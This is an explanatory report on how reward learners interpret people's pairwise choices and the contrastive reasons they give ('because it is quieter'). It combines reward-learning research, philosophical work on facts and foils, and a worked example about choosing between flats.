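# Contrastive explanations of preferences and what they tell a learner about human values

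## Learning what people value from choices and stated reasons

A preference explanation states why someone prefers one option to another. For example, a tenant might say they chose one flat over another "because it is quieter". Such explanations are contrastive, meaning that the speaker cites a difference between the chosen option (which philosophers call the fact) and the rejected one (the foil), and leaves out most of what makes the chosen option worth having. The tenant does not mention that the roof keeps the rain out, although few things about a flat matter more. Human listeners usually allow for such omissions without effort, but it is less clear how a machine should. This matters in practice because developers already train AI systems, including chatbots, on people's choices between options, and several researchers have proposed collecting the reasons for those choices as well.

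### How a reward learner works

A reward function assigns each option a number that represents how good a person considers it. These numbers can't be observed directly, so a program called a reward learner estimates them from evidence about the person. Much of that evidence consists of pairwise comparisons, in which someone sees two options and picks the one they prefer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the usual reason for using comparisons, which is that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores. Once the reward function is estimated, a developer can train a robot or a language model to act in whatever way scores highest.

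To get from choices to numbers, the learner needs an assumption about how the numbers give rise to the choices. The predominant one is the Bradley–Terry model, which carries the names of the two authors who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The probability of choosing either option is one half when their rewards are equal. It rises to about 0.73 for an option whose reward is higher by 1, and to about 0.95 for one whose reward is higher by 3. So the person usually picks the better option but sometimes makes a mistake, more often when the rewards are close. The learner then looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and no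 number of comparisons can determine the absolute level.

This assumption about people can fail. Bradley–Terry cannot represent circular preferences, for instance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a different problem, which arises when people compare short clips of behaviour. In one example, a car in the first clip speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while a car in the second escapes a crash with a scrape. Adding up the rewards inside each clip favours the first car, though most viewers would presumably favour the second. The team found that a model based on the quality of the decisions predicted real human preferences better than adding up rewards did. A choice between two flats doesn't have this complication, so the simple formula is enough for what follows.

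Many learners also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of an option's features. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, used this form to learn how people want a car to drive, with seven features such as speed and distance from the centre of the lane. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, write the ideal reward for a chatbot's answer the same way, with features such as accuracy, coherence and politeness, but they let the weights change from one comparison to the next. Below, the weights stay fixed, and the learner has to get them right to predict choices between options that nobody has yet compared.

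### Two flats

Suppose a tenant judges flats on four yes-or-no features. This example was invented for this report, and the arithmetic applies the published models to it.

| Feature | True weight | Flat A | Flat B | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Quiet | 3 | yes | no | +3 |
| Short commute | 2 | no | yes | −2 |
| Balcony | 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| Total reward | | 9 | 8 | +1 |

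A leads by 1, so the tenant picks A with probability 0.73. Suppose that is what happens.

### What the choice alone supports

The learner knows which features each flat has and which flat won. It does not know the weights. Subtracting B's features from A's leaves 0 for dry, 1 for quiet, −1 for the commute and 1 for the balcony, so the probability of the observed choice is

σ(w_quiet − w_commute + w_balcony).

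Dryness drops out of the expression, so its weight could be 6 or 600 without changing this comparison. The other three weights appear only in combination. Even if the tenant faced these two flats a thousand times and picked A in 73% of them, the learner could conclude only that this combination equals 1. The true weights satisfy that condition, but so do the weights of someone who cares only about a balcony and values it at 1.

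A single choice is even weaker evidence of what the tenant values. Giving the balcony a weight of 10 and everything else zero makes the observed choice almost certain, so these implausible weights fit the data better than the tenant's real ones. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* (2026), a blog post by machine-learning researchers, explains geometrically that one strict preference only confines the weights to one side of a plane.

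In practice a learner starts with some set of weights and adjusts them, rather than surveying all the possible weights, and the first adjustment already goes wrong. From weights of zero, where the formula gives even odds, a standard gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between winner and loser on that feature. With a step size of one, the weights on quiet and the balcony both rise to 0.5. The weight on a short commute falls to −0.5, as if the tenant disliked it, and the weight on dryness stays at zero. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) derive the general result that whenever a feature that does not matter is more common among winners than among losers, the first step gives that feature a positive weight. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) split the lead that a learner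 predicts into a part from features that matter and a part from features that do not. For the flats after one step, the predicted lead is 1.5, and a third of it comes from the balcony.

More comparisons would fix much of this, provided they are varied enough. If the tenant compares noisy flats that differ only in the balcony, the choices will come out even, which pulls the learner's estimate of the balcony's weight back towards zero. But if the city's quiet flats are all in new blocks with balconies, and its noisy ones are all in old blocks without, the choices determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 3. The learner can give all of it to quiet, all of it to the balcony, or half to each, and fit every choice equally well. These splits lead to different predictions when the tenant chooses between a quiet flat without a balcony and an otherwise identical noisy flat with one. The tenant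 will take the quiet flat with probability 0.95, but a learner that gave all the weight to the balcony predicts 0.05.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this kind of error causal misidentification, where the learned reward relies on features that merely accompany what people care about. Their usual examples are the length and formatting of a chatbot's answer. In their analysis, avoiding the error requires every combination of the relevant features to have some chance of appearing in the data. When two features are perfectly correlated, no method can separate their effects using the choices alone. Strong correlations are nearly as bad in practice, because the informative cases are rare. Complete answers are seldom short, for example, so a learner sees few pairs that could show whether people were rewarding completeness or length.

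Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage from correlated qualities on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They labelled pairs of answers using a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, hid the scores from the learner, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in training. With no correlation in training, the learner picked the right answer in 69.3% of new pairs of the same kind, and in 64.5% of pairs where the two qualities pulled in opposite directions. With a training correlation of 0.9, the first figure fell only slightly, to 67.6%, while the second fell to 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so a substantial correlation is realistic. Both qualities had real weight in the reward, so the experiment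 tested whether the learner divides credit correctly between two relevant qualities, not whether it credits a worthless one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also describe the loss as statistical, meaning that enough data could in principle undo it.

Two compatible theorems bear on whether more data of the same kind would be enough. Moya and colleagues prove that the best-fitting weights are generically nonzero on worthless features, even with unlimited comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if people's choices follow Bradley–Terry, an exact fit recovers the true choice probabilities, which in the flat example (short of perfect correlation) would force the balcony's weight to zero. Moya and colleagues' result uses an approximation that holds when predicted leads are small, and "generically" allows exceptions. Choices that follow Bradley–Terry exactly are one exception, because the approximate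 formula returns the true weights for them when reward differences are small. Their theorem therefore matters to the extent that real choices depart from the model, which they probably do. In the experiments that the tie-training post describes, a small neural network stayed at about 25% accuracy on reversed correlations while its training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

In a similar experiment to the one with flats, the same post describes how researchers trained a small language model to choose the better of two hotels. The better hotel depended only on price, distance, star rating and amenities, but in the training data, street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The trained model chose correctly 92% of the time while that correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it.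 Such a strong correlation is artificial, so the results show that a model can learn to rely on irrelevant features but are little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

A learner can rank familiar comparisons accurately and still have learned the wrong reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons, which they labelled using a known true reward. On a task of feeding a patient with a spoon, the learned reward ranked 97.6% of unseen test pairs correctly. But a robot trained to maximise it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so moving it further in that direction also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward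 favoured the direction rather than closeness to the mouth, and the robot carried the spoon towards the patient's head and sometimes past it.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence from human data on chatbots that longer answers are over-represented among the ones people choose, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of preference. But people sometimes do value length, so a learner can't simply ignore it. Two methods of suppressing the learner's use of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. The learner needs another source of information to tell when length mattered and when it merely accompanied something else people valued, because the choices do not contain that information.

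### What the tenant leaves out

An obvious way to learn why someone prefers one option to another is to ask them. Basu and colleagues called comparisons "far less informative" than demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and had their learner also ask which feature was most responsible for the preference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar object that binary comparisons "do not reveal why a particular choice was made" and recommend that people add a short rationale. Wang and colleagues note that most preference datasets still contain only the verdicts. They also found that when AI judges correctly chose between two answers, 20 to 30% of their verdicts came with a flawed critique. Because a judge choosing between two answers can be right by chance, a correct verdict is only weak evidence that its reasons were sound.

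When the learner asks why, the tenant replies that A is better "because it is quieter". This is true, since quietness is the only feature that adds to A's lead. The choice alone gave the learner no reason to attribute the preference more to quietness and less to the balcony. The reply does, but it mentions only one of the four features.

Although dryness has twice the weight of quiet, it is missing from the explanation because both flats are dry. A shared feature cannot explain a preference between them, however much it matters. If B had been damp, its reward would have dropped from 8 to 2, and the tenant would have picked A about 999 times in 1,000.

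The commute is also missing, but for a different reason. It is an opposing feature, meaning that the rejected flat is better on it. The tenant cares about the commute two thirds as much as about quiet, and accepted a worse one to get the quieter flat. There is no obvious place to mention that in a reason for choosing A.

Like quietness, the balcony is something A has and B does not. The tenant does not mention it because it is worth nothing to them.

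When the tenant doesn't mention a feature, the learner can't tell from the reply whether its weight is 6, 2 or 0. A learner that assumes unmentioned features are unimportant, as the algorithm in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) does for the comparison at hand, would be right about the balcony. If it applied that assumption to flats in general, it would also wrongly conclude that the tenant does not mind damp. A learner that infers nothing from omissions avoids that mistake but loses information, because the tenant could have cited the balcony and did not. What should the learner infer from the reason the tenant gives and from the features the tenant leaves out?

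## Explaining why one thing rather than another

The learner asked why the tenant took flat A rather than flat B. Philosophers have studied questions of this form since about 1980, mostly with examples from medicine, travel and sport. They disagree about what counts as an answer, which affects what a listener may conclude from one.

### Facts, foils and contrast classes

Questions that begin with "why" are often ambiguous. In Bas van Fraassen's example, someone who asks why Adam ate the apple might want to know why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. Hunger explains why Adam didn't throw the apple away, but not why he chose it over other fruit.

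Van Fraassen used the term "contrast class" for the set of possibilities that the asker has in mind. The set consists of the fact, which came true, and the foils, which did not. Alan Garfinkel made a similar point with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which Miller (2021) retells in *Contrastive explanation*. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Likewise, "because it is quieter" may explain why the tenant took A rather than B, but not why they are moving house.

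### Why "rather than" does not mean "and not"

The simplest theory of these questions, which Dennis Temple defended in 1988, treats "P rather than Q" as "P and not Q". On this view, explaining why P rather than Q means explaining why P happened and why Q did not.

In Peter Lipton's best-known counterexample, Smith has contracted paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and Jones has not. Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that we can explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis by saying that only Smith had untreated syphilis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so Smith's syphilis only partly explains why he did. If an answer can explain why P rather than Q without fully explaining P, then explaining the contrast can't consist in explaining P and adding something.

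Lipton also uses the case to argue against the idea that we explain why P rather than Q by explaining P and then noting that P ruled out Q. Smith's illness did not rule out Jones's, since it did nothing to protect him. The idea also fails when P and Q exclude each other, as when only one runner can win a race. It implies that whatever explains why Johnson won explains equally well why he beat each of his rivals, which is often false.

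Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, objects that the question about Smith and Jones is really two questions, one about each man, and that a single generalisation about syphilis answers both. If so, the example is poor evidence against Temple. However, Gijsbers deliberately sets aside the fact that syphilis only sometimes leads to paresis, and the argument against Temple depends on that fact.

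Gijsbers rejects Temple's theory anyway, because of another of Lipton's examples. Lipton saw the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out. According to Gijsbers, the speaker can take it for granted that Lipton saw one of the two plays when the question includes "rather than *Candide*", but not when the question is just why he saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers adds that a preference doesn't imply liking. Someone can hate contemporary plays and still prefer them to older ones, which they hate more. Similarly, a tenant who dislikes both flats can still prefer A because it is quieter.

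### Lewis's test and Lipton's

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that every event has an enormous causal history, and that to explain the event is to give some information about that history. Someone who asks why P rather than Q wants to know about a part of P's history that would not have been part of Q's history if Q had happened instead. Lewis's example is his visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains would have been the wrong answer, because it would also have been a cause of his going to any of the others.

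Lipton agrees about this case but then supposes that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would no longer explain why Lewis went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it was a cause of his going to Melbourne and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Smith's syphilis also passes the test, even if Jones had syphilis too.

The test could be repaired by asking about kinds of cause, so that any invitation counts and not just the one from Monash. It would then correctly reject the Monash invitation as an explanation when both universities invite Lewis. But it would also reject the good explanation in the original story, where only Monash invited him. If Lewis only goes where someone invites him, an invitation would have been a cause of his going to Oxford too, even though Oxford never sent one.

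Lipton's alternative, the difference condition, concerns the foil's actual history. To explain why P rather than Q, one cites a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". The Monash invitation explains the trip as long as Oxford didn't also invite Lewis. Lipton took the idea from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for the cause of an effect by comparing a case where it occurs with a similar case where it doesn't.

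Lewis's test handles another of Lipton's examples better than the difference condition does. Johnson wins a race at high altitude. If Johnson runs especially well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. Lewis's test gives both results, because the altitude would have helped to cause a win by Williams but not a win by Christie. The difference condition is harder to apply, since all three ran at the same altitude. To find a difference, one has to redescribe the cause as Johnson's ability at altitude, which Christie lacks and Williams shares. Lipton counts the case in favour of Lewis's model, and illustrates his own condition with steroids that only one runner took. He leaves open how one may describe a cause when applying the condition.

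A feature that two options share can sometimes explain a preference between them. Suppose two flats are on the same loud street and only one has double glazing. A tenant who takes that one could reasonably explain, "because the street is so loud". The rule that shared features cannot explain a preference assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, in which a shared feature adds the same amount to both totals. The rule can fail when the value of one feature depends on another, as the value of double glazing depends on the noise outside.

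Lipton concedes that there is usually more than one causal difference between fact and foil. He leaves open what an explanation requires when several differences work in the same direction, or when some work against others. The tenant's choice is an example of the second case, since B has the shorter commute.

### Miller's definitions, applied to the flats

Miller formalizes the difference condition with structural causal models, in which fixed rules determine each variable's value from the values of others. One can change a value and work out what would have followed. Roughly, an event causes an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the event, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. A cause may combine several events, but only if all of them are needed.

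A contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables, X = x and X = y. The pair explains why P rather than Q if

- X = x is at least part of a cause of P;
- Q did not happen;
- X = y would be at least part of a cause of Q in some hypothetical situation that the model allows;
- the two settings have no value in common;
- no larger set of variables meets these conditions.

Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. In its simplified scheme, bees and flies both have six legs, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Having six legs is a cause of the verdict "bee", because the program would not have classified an animal with eight legs as a bee. The causes of the verdict "bee rather than fly" are the stinger and the number of wings, but not the six legs, since flies have those too.

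The definition above covers what Miller calls counterfactual questions, where the foil never happened. Miller gives a second definition for bi-factual questions, where the fact and the foil both happened but in different situations. The question about Smith and Jones is bi-factual, and so is a doctor's question about why two similar patients received different diagnoses. Answering a bi-factual question doesn't require imagining a hypothetical situation, because X = y has to be part of the actual cause of what happened in the other case.

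"Why did you choose A rather than B?" is a counterfactual question, because the tenant took only one flat. "Why do you prefer A to B?" is harder to classify. The tenant could have had the opposite preference, which suggests that the question is counterfactual. But both flats exist and the tenant values each of them, so it can also be read as a bi-factual question: "Why is A worth 9 to you, while B is worth 8?"

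Miller doesn't discuss preferences, but applying the definitions to the two flats shows that the classification matters. Suppose the tenant always takes the flat with the higher reward. For the counterfactual question, a cause is anything about the flats that could have changed the choice. If A had been noisy, its reward would have been 6 and the tenant would have taken B, so A's quietness is a cause. If A had been damp, its reward would have been 3 and the tenant would again have taken B, so A's dryness is a cause too, although B is just as dry. Under this definition, the Monash invitation is also a cause when both universities invite Lewis, provided that he would have gone to Oxford without it. In that respect the definition is closer to Lewis's test than to the condition Miller set out to formalise.

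For the bi-factual question, each flat's reward is an outcome with its own causes. Dryness affects both rewards, but it has the same value in both flats, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The balcony differs between the flats but has no effect on either reward. The difference therefore comes from quietness and the commute, whose effects of +3 and −2 add up to A's lead of 1.

The bi-factual interpretation fits the way people talk much better. "Because A isn't damp" would be a strange reason for preferring one of two dry flats, and most listeners would take it to mean that B is damp. Gijsbers's account of the paresis case also supports this interpretation. One generalisation about syphilis applies separately to Smith and to Jones, just as one reward function applies separately to each flat. But the choice itself is more like a prize that only one person can win, a case Gijsbers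 treats as a single question.

Lipton's explanation of what foils are for helps connect the two interpretations. If someone asks only how things would have been different had the tenant not taken A, there are too many possibilities to give a sensible answer. A might have been damp, or expensive, or already let. Naming B narrows the question by specifying what the tenant would have done instead and by holding fixed whatever A and B have in common. If both are dry, A's dryness no longer counts as something that could have tipped the choice. Lipton notes that this works even when the asker doesn't know all the similarities. The learner can therefore ask a clear question about A and B without knowing that the tenant cares about damp, but the answer won't reveal this preference, because dryness is held fixed.

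### Whether every explanation has a foil

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel thought that all explanations are contrastive, even when nobody mentions a foil. Khalifa also firmly supports this view, called contrastivism, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*. The main argument for it is that questions like the one about Adam are ambiguous, and nobody can answer them properly without knowing the intended contrast. If the asker says they have no particular foil in mind, the contrastivist can still take them to be asking why Adam ate the apple rather than not eating it.

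Critics reply that this last foil adds nothing. Saying "rather than *Candide*" lets a speaker assume that Lipton saw one of two plays, but everyone already assumes that Adam either ate the apple or didn't.

The two sides can agree on most of this if non-contrastive explanations are full ones and contrastive explanations are parts of them. A question with no foil would ask for everything that made a difference to the event, and a foil would limit the request. Lewis's account fits this view, although he accepts plain why-questions as well as contrastive ones. He calls the whole truth about an event's causal history its whole explanation, and thinks nobody could know or convey that much, so every answer is partial. The remaining dispute is largely about which of the two should be called an explanation. For the tenant, a full account of why A is worth 9 would include dryness, with its weight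 of 6. Comparing A with B brings out only quietness and the commute, while comparing A with a damp but otherwise identical flat would bring out only dryness.

Lewis argued that a chance event can have a plain explanation but not a contrastive one, because its causal history would have been the same if the other outcome had occurred. In the Bradley–Terry model, the tenant picks A with probability 0.73. If that probability reflects genuine chance, Lewis would say that nothing explains why they picked A rather than B this time. The philosopher Elliott Sober instead holds that a probabilistic hypothesis can explain why one outcome occurred rather than another only if it makes that outcome more probable than the other. The tenant's reward function meets this requirement when they pick A, but it could not explain a choice of B, which has a probability of 0.27.

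This problem affects the choice but not the ranking. A's reward is higher than B's whichever flat the tenant picks, and the features of the flats explain why.

### What the tenant has asserted

The choice and the ranking should also be kept apart because an explanation of the choice gives its causes, which may have nothing to do with how good the flats are. For example, the tenant may have chosen A because B's landlord never rang back. A justification of the ranking gives the considerations that make A better by the tenant's standards.

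People use the word "explanation" for both excuses and justifications. Khalifa draws on social psychology research on the accounts people give when someone objects to their conduct. Someone who offers an excuse denies responsibility, while someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility and defends what they did. Suppose the tenant's partner, who now has the longer journey to work, asks why the tenant took A rather than B. "B's landlord never rang back" is an excuse, and "it is quieter" is a justification. A reward learner should treat the two differently, because the excuse suggests that the choice is weak evidence about the weights, whereas the justification is itself evidence about one of them, at least if the tenant is sincere and knows their own reasons.

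If so, the tenant has asserted that A is quieter than B and that this counts in A's favour (w_quiet > 0). The comparison matters, as it does in another of Lipton's examples, where Kate wins an essay prize rather than Frank. Saying that she wrote a good essay isn't enough to explain this, because hers had to be better than his. If the tenant had said only that A is quiet, a listener could still have inferred that B is not quiet by assuming the difference condition, but not by relying on Lewis's test, which A's quietness would pass even if B were equally quiet.

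The safer interpretation of "because it is quieter" is only that the cited difference counted in favour of the chosen option. This can be called the difference reading. A stronger interpretation adds that the tenant would have preferred B if A had not been quieter. That is true in the example, where A without its quietness would be worth 6 to the tenant, against 8 for B. But if the tenant had also valued A's balcony at 4, A would have led by 5, and would still have led by 2 without being quieter. "Because it is quieter" would still have been a true reason, though not the only one.

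On that reading, the reply rules out some of the mistaken weights that the choice allowed. For example, the person who cares only about a balcony could not truthfully give the tenant's reason. But someone who gives quiet a weight of 0.1, the balcony 0.9 and the commute zero could truthfully give it, because A's quietness would count slightly in its favour, and they would also choose A with probability 0.73. It would be odd of them to mention quietness and not the balcony, but the difference reading doesn't cover how people select reasons.

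The reply therefore doesn't show how much quiet matters to the tenant, or whether the commute, the balcony or dryness matters at all. It also doesn't explain why they want quiet, but that doesn't make it a defective answer. In his 1990 article *Contrastive Explanation*, Lipton observes that a cause can explain something even if nobody has explained the cause. Like the choice itself, the reason doesn't show how good either flat is, since a flat can be quieter than B and still be loud.

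## Which alternative the explanation is about

A tenant might choose flat A over flat B because A is quieter, but prefer A to flat C for a different reason, even though nothing about A or the tenant has changed. Speakers often don't mention the alternative, so the listener has to work it out. A listener who gets it wrong can misunderstand an honest explanation.

### A third flat

Suppose the tenant also views flat C, which is damp but quiet, with a short commute and a balcony. (Flat C and its score are this report's own additions.) C scores 5, against 9 for A and 8 for B. A is no quieter than C, so quietness can't explain why the tenant prefers A to C. The tenant would say "because it is dry", which would not explain the preference for A over B.

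Some philosophers think that all reasons for action work this way. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism*, having vegetarian guests is a reason to make vegetable lasagna rather than roast duck, but not rather than mushroom risotto. Such comparisons can also leave out the best option. If you can cycle, take the bus or drive to work, it may be true that you ought to take the bus rather than drive, even though cycling would be better than both. Likewise, the tenant has a good reason to prefer B to C, although A is better than either.

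A reward learner can model reasons as dependent on the foil while keeping values fixed. Quiet is worth 3 to the tenant in every comparison, but it affects A's lead only when the other flat is noisy. If the tenant always picks the better flat, the three possible comparisons reveal the following.

| Preference | Lead | Reason given | What the choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | "It is quieter" | w_quiet + w_balcony > w_commute |
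| A over C | 4 | "It is dry" | w_dry > w_commute |
| B over C | 3 | "It is dry" | w_dry > w_quiet + w_balcony |

The learner can tell from the first two rows that dryness matters more than the commute, and that quiet and the balcony together also matter more than the commute. It can't tell whether dryness matters more than quiet. Suppose another tenant gives dryness a weight of 3 and quiet a weight of 6, with the other weights unchanged. For this tenant, A scores 9, B scores 5 and C scores 8. They would also choose A over both others, and could give the same two reasons, but they would choose C, the damp, quiet flat, over B, the dry, noisy one. To tell the two tenants apart, the learner has to ask which of B and C they prefer. If a tenant prefers B, dryness matters more to them than quiet, as long as they don't dislike balconies.

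The learner could skip that question if it knew how often the tenant would make each choice. Under Bradley–Terry, if the tenant picks A over B 73% of the time and A over C 98% of the time, then A leads B by 1 and C by 4, so B leads C by 3. But estimating these rates requires many repeated choices, and people rarely choose between the same two flats more than once. The method also relies on the model being accurate at the extremes, where increasing the lead from 3 to 4 raises the choice rate only from 95% to 98%.

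Even exact frequencies for these three flats would not determine all four weights, because the third lead always follows from the other two. Four unknown weights require four independent comparisons, and so at least five flats. The simplest design compares A with four foils that each differ from it in one feature, so that each lead depends on a single weight. However, the tenant would choose A over an otherwise identical damp flat about 99.8% of the time, or about 99.9% if dryness were worth 7 instead of 6. To distinguish these weights, the learner would have to count the very rare times the tenant mistakenly chose the damp flat. It would learn more from a comparison in which the tenant had to give up quiet to get dryness, where the same change in weight moves the probability from 95% to 98%.

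The tenant's reason is also redundant when the foil differs from the chosen flat in only one feature. If the flats differ only in dryness, the learner already knows that dryness is the reason, at least if the reward is a weighted sum. Asking for a reason is useful when several features differ at once, as they usually do in real choices.

### Working out an unstated foil

The answer about banks and money attributed to Willie Sutton missed the journalist's point because it addressed the wrong foil. According to Futility Closet's *Willie Sutton* (2005), Sutton never said it, and credited the line to a reporter who needed to fill space. His own reason was "Because I enjoyed it. I loved it." This does answer the journalist's question, since enjoying robbery explains why he didn't give it up.

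Most readers of the anecdote see immediately that Sutton has misunderstood the question, although nobody in it states a foil. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested three ideas about how people infer an unstated foil. The first is that they use surprise, which is a likely clue because, as Miller notes, people tend to ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens, and the foil is what they had expected. The second is that the foil might be whichever alternative most resembles the actual event. The third is that people look for what could have happened instead once they know the outcome.

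They recruited 200 people in the United States and had each read 15 short vignettes, consisting of five scenarios in three versions each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. One group of about 50 people chose what the asker meant: why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups of about the same size judged the corresponding events. The first said what could happen next, without knowing what Sally did. The other two knew she had opened the window. One of these said which alternative was closest to that, and the other said what could have happened instead.

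| Judgment | Correlation with the foil people chose | Share of variation explained on its own |
|---|---|---|
| What could have happened instead | .82 | 67% |
| What is closest to what happened | .62 | 37% |
| What could happen next | .58 | 33% |

When Besch and Gerstenberg combined all three judgments in one model, it explained 72% of the variation, only slightly more than the best single judgment. A separate analysis of individual answers gave a similar ranking, although expectations about what would happen next did worse there than assuming every foil was equally likely.

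The authors illustrate the difference with a version of the window scenario in which only Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before the event, a reader might expect Frank to act, or someone to turn on the air conditioning. Once Sally has opened the window, the reader can infer that she was hot too, or was doing Frank a favour. It then seems odd that she didn't use the air conditioning, so using it becomes the natural foil.

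These results support the idea that people use the outcome to work out the foil, but the correlation of .82 probably overstates how much they explain. Asking what could have happened instead is close to asking for the foil directly, so the two judgments should agree to some extent whatever the psychology. Judgments about what could happen next and what could have happened instead were also strongly correlated (.86), which makes their effects hard to separate. Participants also chose from three prepared foils, whereas someone answering a real question has to think of the possibilities first.

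Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, sampling 50 answers from each model for every vignette and question. The model's most common choice of foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing would match in about 5. A model's own judgments of what else could have happened explained 37% of the variation in its choice of foils for GPT-5.2 and 31% for Llama, but only 16% for Mistral and 3% for Qwen. In the analysis of individual answers, none of the three judgments predicted any model's choices better than assuming equal odds.

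The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and all four are older than today's best models, so the results are weak evidence about what current systems could do if allowed to reason. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why. A reward learner can do the same in its own questions by asking "why A rather than B?". That doesn't help with reasons that people volunteer, where the learner has to infer the speaker's foil.

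### When the alternative is not on the screen

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating almost any human feedback as a choice from a set of options. If S is the set, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c | S) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in S, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better options. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The foils are the other options in the sum, so the learner can't use the formula without deciding what they were.

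The set of alternatives is explicit when someone compares two displayed options, but implicit in most other feedback. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on, and someone who demonstrates a task has chosen one way of doing it over all the others they could have shown.

A larger set of foils can reveal more about what matters to a person. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a goal. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the robot learns nothing about the value of getting there. If the person demonstrates a route, the robot can treat every other route as a foil, including those that never reach the goal, and so learn that the goal matters. Comparing flats A and B likewise reveals nothing about dryness. A tenant who picked A from all the flats in the city, some of them damp, would give the learner evidence that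 they care about dryness, but only if they had really considered the damp ones.

Ratings have implicit foils too. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for what the person expected, which the robot may never have seen. Suppose the tenant in the flat example visits B and gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. With β = 1, the probability of a thumbs up is 0.27 if the tenant expected a flat as good as A, and 0.95 if they expected one like C. The flat and the weights are the same in both cases, so a learner that treats the ratings as direct measurements of B's value would mistake low expectations for high value.

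Free-form comments are even harder to interpret. A user who says a chatbot's answer is "too long" may be comparing it with the previous answer, with the answer they expected, or with the shortest adequate answer. In the first case, the comment is evidence about two particular answers. In the last, the user may have wanted the same content in fewer words, in which case a learner that cuts content has misunderstood. The learner could ask which comparison the user meant, or show a shorter version and ask whether it is better.

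People who are shown two options may still compare the chosen one with something else. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". The foil may be another choice, the normal case, or what the person should have done. Suppose the tenant sees only A and B on the screen and says they chose A "because it is dry". B is dry too, so dryness can't be why they prefer A to B. Perhaps they live in a damp flat now and are comparing A with that. The answer would still be good evidence that they value dryness, but it wouldn't explain the choice the learner observed.

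The wording of the question also affects which foil people use. Hilton describes experiments by Ann McGill on questions such as "Why did you choose chemistry?" People tended to explain their own choice by citing something about chemistry, which implicitly compares it with other subjects. They tended to explain a roommate's choice by citing something about the roommate, which implicitly compares the roommate with other students. The gap became much smaller when McGill asked why "you in particular" chose chemistry. A learner that asks "Why did you choose A?" could get the answer "because I work nights", which explains why this tenant chose A when other people might not. The answer suggests that the tenant values quiet, but it doesn't include a feature of either flat.

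Even people who compare exactly the two options on display may disagree about what those options include. One tenant, for example, might believe that B's noisy neighbour is about to move out. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people choose between clips of behaviour that stop partway through. The paper's model scores each clip by its rewards so far plus the value of what the person believes will happen next. Two people with the same goal can make different choices because they expect different continuations. In a simulated example, a learner that used this model recovered the shared reward function from the choices of two such people. Differing beliefs therefore need not prevent learning if the learner allows for them.

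### When the learner assumes the wrong foil

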